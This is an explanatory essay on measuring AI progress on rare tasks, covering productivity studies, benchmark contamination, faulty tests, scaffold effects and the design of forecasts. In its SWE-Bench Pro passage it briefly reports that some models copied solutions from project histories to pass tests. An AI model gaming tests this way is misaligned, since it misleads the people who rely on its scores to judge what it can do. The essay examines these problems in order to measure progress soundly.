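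In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reports projections by economists that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. He traces the gap between these projections and the expectations of AI companies largely to the economists' view of weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030 but expects most of them to be things like energy supply rather than human labour. If so, solving rarer tasks would stop being the main way to raise output.

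Automation can also finish slowly when data from automated tasks helps to automate others. In the model of this process in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law in time, even if machines eventually do everything. For example, if that share were inversely proportional to time and stood at 20% in year 10, it would reach 10% in year 20 and 5% in year 40.

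### More code, fewer releases

Software offers some of the best evidence on these models because its records cover each stage from writing code to publishing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what they did next. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

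| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that people still review changes and launch products. They estimate σ at 0.25, the value in the earlier table. Some of the difference may come from how output is counted, since a release counts once however many improvements it contains. Agents may also write more lines than a person would for the same feature.

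Users don't seem to have benefited much from the extra programs. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps increased broadly across four app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, so it could miss a large part of the benefit.

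Another study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), shows what can happen when people become the bottleneck. It analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged into the main code within twelve months. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month.

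The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human ones did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging. The company had in effect made checking much less work, apparently without more mistakes, so this weak link limited output less than one might expect from the models. But developers don't reverse a change if nobody notices the fault in it, and reviews also teach engineers how their colleagues' code works.

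The gain was largest in codebases the company started since 2022 and very small in older ones. This fits Wentworth's point about context, although older code may simply have needed less new work.

The doubling of output isn't a typical result, because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and developers chose when to start using them. Under the strictest comparison, output rose by half. The study also counted pull requests rather than releases, so its result doesn't contradict the smaller gain in finished software. To find out whether the lighter review was a real saving, researchers could take a random sample of changes that people had approved without comment, have experienced engineers review them thoroughly, and compare the cost of the faults they find with the hours the company saved.

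## Checking a claim that the tail has shrunk

A rise in output doesn't show whether agents have taken over common tasks or rare ones. A claim that they have shrunk the tail depends on how it defines the tail, which tasks stay on the list, whether the tests are sound, and which tasks the testers can grade. An imaginary office with four task classes shows how much a mistake in each of these matters.

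| Task class | Share of requests | Share of hours | When agents solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 30% | Year one |
| Q | 20% | 20% | Year two |
| R | 9% | 30% | Not yet |
| S | 1% | 20% | Year two |

The solved share rises from 70% to 91% by requests, and from 30% to 70% by hours.

### Circular definitions

If "the tail" means whatever AI can't yet do, it consists of Q, R and S after the first year and of R alone after the second. Agents can never solve any of this tail, because a class leaves it as soon as they solve it. The tail shrinks from 30% of requests to 9%, but these figures are just the unsolved share of all requests. That share would also fall if agents learned only common tasks, so the drop isn't evidence for or against a claim about rare ones.

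Some test makers deliberately use a moving definition. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that people can solve without special knowledge. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the series measures the remaining gap between current AI and a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, so each version goes beyond the last. In the third, an agent has to work out a game's rules and goal by playing it. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 97.5% on the first version, 92.5% on the second and 7.8% on the third. Someone who saw only the last score might conclude that AI had made little progress on unfamiliar puzzles.

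Fixing the boundary at what AI can do today causes a different problem. Erdil gives two examples from economics. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Models that learn from examples later did work for which nobody had written such rules. In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He treats about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, as exposed to language models and 23% of those as worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumes the other 95.4% contribute nothing for a decade, so the estimate leaves out whatever agents learn to do in that time.

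Ranking the classes by how often people needed them in a base year, and using the same ranking for every year, avoids both mistakes. In the imaginary office, R and S are then the tail in both years.

### Lists that change as models improve

Benchmark makers tend to replace a test once models do well on it. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute the constant demand for new tests to better models and to test questions that have probably ended up in training data. Replacing a test helps researchers find weaknesses, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. In the office example, agents score 70% on the full list in year one because they can do P. If the testers then drop P, and agents can do Q and S in year two, they score 70% again, because Q and S make up 21 of the remaining 30 percentage points of requests. The score stays the same even though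 the solved share of the original list has risen to 91%.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that between those two results, in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven. Two of the remaining 43 are public and don't count towards the score.

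The corrections can't explain most of the rise. An early score of about 5% means a model solved two or three problems. Even if the early models had missed all 12 of the corrected problems only because of errors, they would have solved at most 15 of the 41 that now count, or 37%.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems selected from those associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, none of which had been solved by a person or machine. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. This is far below the same model's 97.6% on the previous list because the new test started with only unsolved problems.

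Higher scores on a fixed list of tasks aren't enough to show that the tail has shrunk if the scaffold also changed. In ARC-AGI-3's standard scaffold, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, the best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra scored 99.9% in a second scaffold, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Many reports compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had made the same comparison.

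In the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The scaffold affects the older model's score too, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user choosing an agent today can reasonably use the score in the best scaffold available, but a claim about progress should be based on running the old and new models in the same scaffold.

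### What hard problems say about everyday ones

A nearly perfect score on Tier 4 is weak evidence of how well an agent handles rare everyday tasks. Users rarely ask for research-level mathematics, but they also rarely ask for thousands of other tasks, such as working out which customers a faulty invoice template has affected. The two kinds of task need different skills, and mathematicians' problems make up a tiny part of the tail, whether it is measured by requests, hours or pay.

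One model's scores can vary widely between tasks. OpenAI's announcement reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's own data science tasks. The best model in mathematics also may not be the best at programming. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics on an index that combines many benchmarks. For software engineering, Astra has 164, below Claude Fable 5.1's score of 167.

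Models have done worse on some everyday tasks than their reputation would suggest. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a test with a piece of IKEA furniture. Staff laid out and labelled the parts, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models, which were already strong at graduate-level science questions, got about 40% right in May 2026, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Newer models may do better.

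The main argument for using scores on hard tests to draw conclusions about other tasks is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Developers may be working on many fields separately, for example by buying training data for each, or a general ability may underlie all the scores. When mathematics scores rise, performance on a rare task that no developer has prepared for should improve somewhat under the second explanation but little under the first.

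Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, which is some evidence of general ability because developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. But puzzles have definite answers, so researchers would learn more about rare office work by sampling rare requests and having agents try them.

### Sound tasks and clean training data

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public Python projects. The agent reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, which hidden tests then check. Over six months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. This small gain does not by itself show that agents had reached a core of programming tasks that were too hard for them.

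The tests were a large part of the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another, the description covers one of three bugs, but the tests check all three.

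If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score on the benchmark would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, but these 82 alone make up 16%.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included that parameter from a later version of the software. In a separate check, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Because faulty tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, an agent that scores 80% could be much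 weaker or much stronger than its score suggests.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after its audit found broken tasks. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which made the tail of harder programming work appear to be shrinking rapidly. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, among the 731 public tasks, OpenAI's automated pipeline with a researcher's review found 200 broken tasks, and its human engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

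The best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, because its score of 80.3% is 587 tasks and the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. By the same count, weak tests that let incomplete fixes through were the main fault in only about 30 tasks, so the model passed at least 26 others despite unfair tests or a misleading description. It may have guessed well from the surrounding code or already known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

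New tasks help show how much of a model's performance depends on answers it saw in training. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Because models' training data may include descriptions of older flaws, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | Version with recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
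| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so exposure to old answers may not explain the whole drop. Both versions show that Astra is better than Sol, but only the original suggests that models have solved this kind of task.

In the imaginary office, either fault could change the result. If agents passed Q only because they had seen the answers, the solved share in year two is 71% by requests and 50% by hours. If 30% of the tests for R reject correct work, R will look unsolved no matter how good agents become.

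### Tasks that are easy to grade

A sound test can still overstate progress if it covers only work that a program can check. Developers can train models on such work automatically, and the AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Test makers prefer the same tasks because they are easy to grade. Benchmarks therefore tend to contain the work on which models have improved most.

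The same thing can happen within a single task. A program can check whether a code change works, but it is harder to check whether the change is clear and fits the rest of the project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The study involved four maintainers from three projects and 296 code changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

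A manager who saw a score of 60% and expected agents to fix 60% of the company's bugs without help might therefore get about half that many usable fixes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do.

If the imaginary office can't grade R automatically and leaves it out, the measured solved share in year two is 100% by both requests and hours. The testers should keep R on the list and report a range. Without any evidence about R, that range is 91% to 100% by requests and 70% to 100% by hours.

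Human judges can narrow the range. Epoch AI suggests using competitions and reviews in which people already judge one another's work, such as conference awards, law journals and short-story contests. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Nobody yet knows how well gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI considers it possible that very little is lost, and the selection of checkable tasks would then matter much less.

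### How much of the gain came from rare classes

Even when the definition, list and tests are sound, the choice of weights can change where progress appears to have come from. In the office, the rare classes R and S make up 10% of requests and 50% of hours. By the end of year two, agents have solved S but not R, so they have solved a tenth of the rare work by requests and two fifths by hours.

Weighted by requests, the solved share rises 21 percentage points between the two years, and S contributes one of them. Weighted by hours, it rises 40 points, and S contributes 20. Someone who weights by requests would therefore credit nearly all the second year's progress to Q, a fairly common class, while someone who weights by hours would credit half of it to S, the rarest class.

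Counting can mislead even more when a few cases cause most of the harm. *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical fire insurer that deals with each cause of fire as claims come in. It eventually prevents 95% of fires, but its expected profit is still negative infinity because the rarest fires, which it has done nothing about, are so expensive.

A small sample can also miss a rare class entirely. In a random sample of 100 requests from the office, S has a 37% chance of not appearing at all (0.99^100). If it doesn't appear, the testers would estimate the solved share by hours at 62.5% instead of 70%, and conclude that agents had solved none of the rare work. Nautilus gives a more extreme example, in which a million numbers average about 1,000 until one value of 10 billion raises the average roughly tenfold. Testers should therefore sample rare classes separately, in larger numbers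 than their share of requests would give them.

### A form for forecasts

If a forecast about the tail has vague terms, it can fail all these checks without anyone noticing. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market question, avoids this by specifying the highest reported score by December 31, 2026, and counting an updated version of the test if it is of comparable difficulty. That rule mattered when Epoch AI corrected the problems in June. In May 2026, traders had given a score of 90% or more a 4% chance, and Astra passed that mark in September.

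The next table fills in a form of this kind for an imaginary insurance company. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work covered | Everything that a random sample of staff did on a computer on random days in 2026, including work they never gave to AI |
| Tail | Classes with less than 0.1% of requests each in that sample; the list and its divisions stay fixed from January 31, 2027 |
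| Weight | Hours a skilled person needed without AI in 2026 |
| Classes tested | 40 tail classes, drawn at random with chances in proportion to their hours; the same 40 each time |
| Bar for one class | At most one failure in 100 new, private tasks, with one submission per task and no human help |
| Grading | Two experienced employees judge whether they would use the result without edits; a class they can't judge counts as unsolved |
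| Agent | The best publicly available model at each date, in the same scaffold, at no more than half the cost of a person |
| Starting point | Agents pass 8 of the 40 classes in February 2027 |
| Forecast | A 70% chance that agents pass at least 16 of the 40 by December 31, 2027 |
| If a task is faulty | The testers correct it and grade the saved work from both dates again |
| Score | (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't |

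The draw favours classes with more hours, so the share of the 40 that agents pass is an estimate of the solved share of the tail, measured in hours. If the forecast came true, this share would rise from 20% to at least 40%. An agent with a true success rate of 95% on a class would meet the bar only about 4% of the time, and one at 99% about 74% of the time. The bar will therefore exclude some classes that agents have solved, but it will seldom include one that they haven't.

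The last row is the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The forecaster would get 0.09 if agents passed at least 16 classes and 0.49 if they didn't. The traders' 4% for Tier 4 would get 0.92. One result is weak evidence about a forecaster, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but an average over many forecasts shows whether their probabilities are reliable.

To test the claim that most of the benefit comes from ever rarer tasks, the company would also need to fill in the form for its common classes and compare the hours that agents take over in each group. Suppose agents doubled their solved share of the tail but took over ten times as many hours of common work as of tail work. The forecast would come true, but the claim would be wrong for that company and year.
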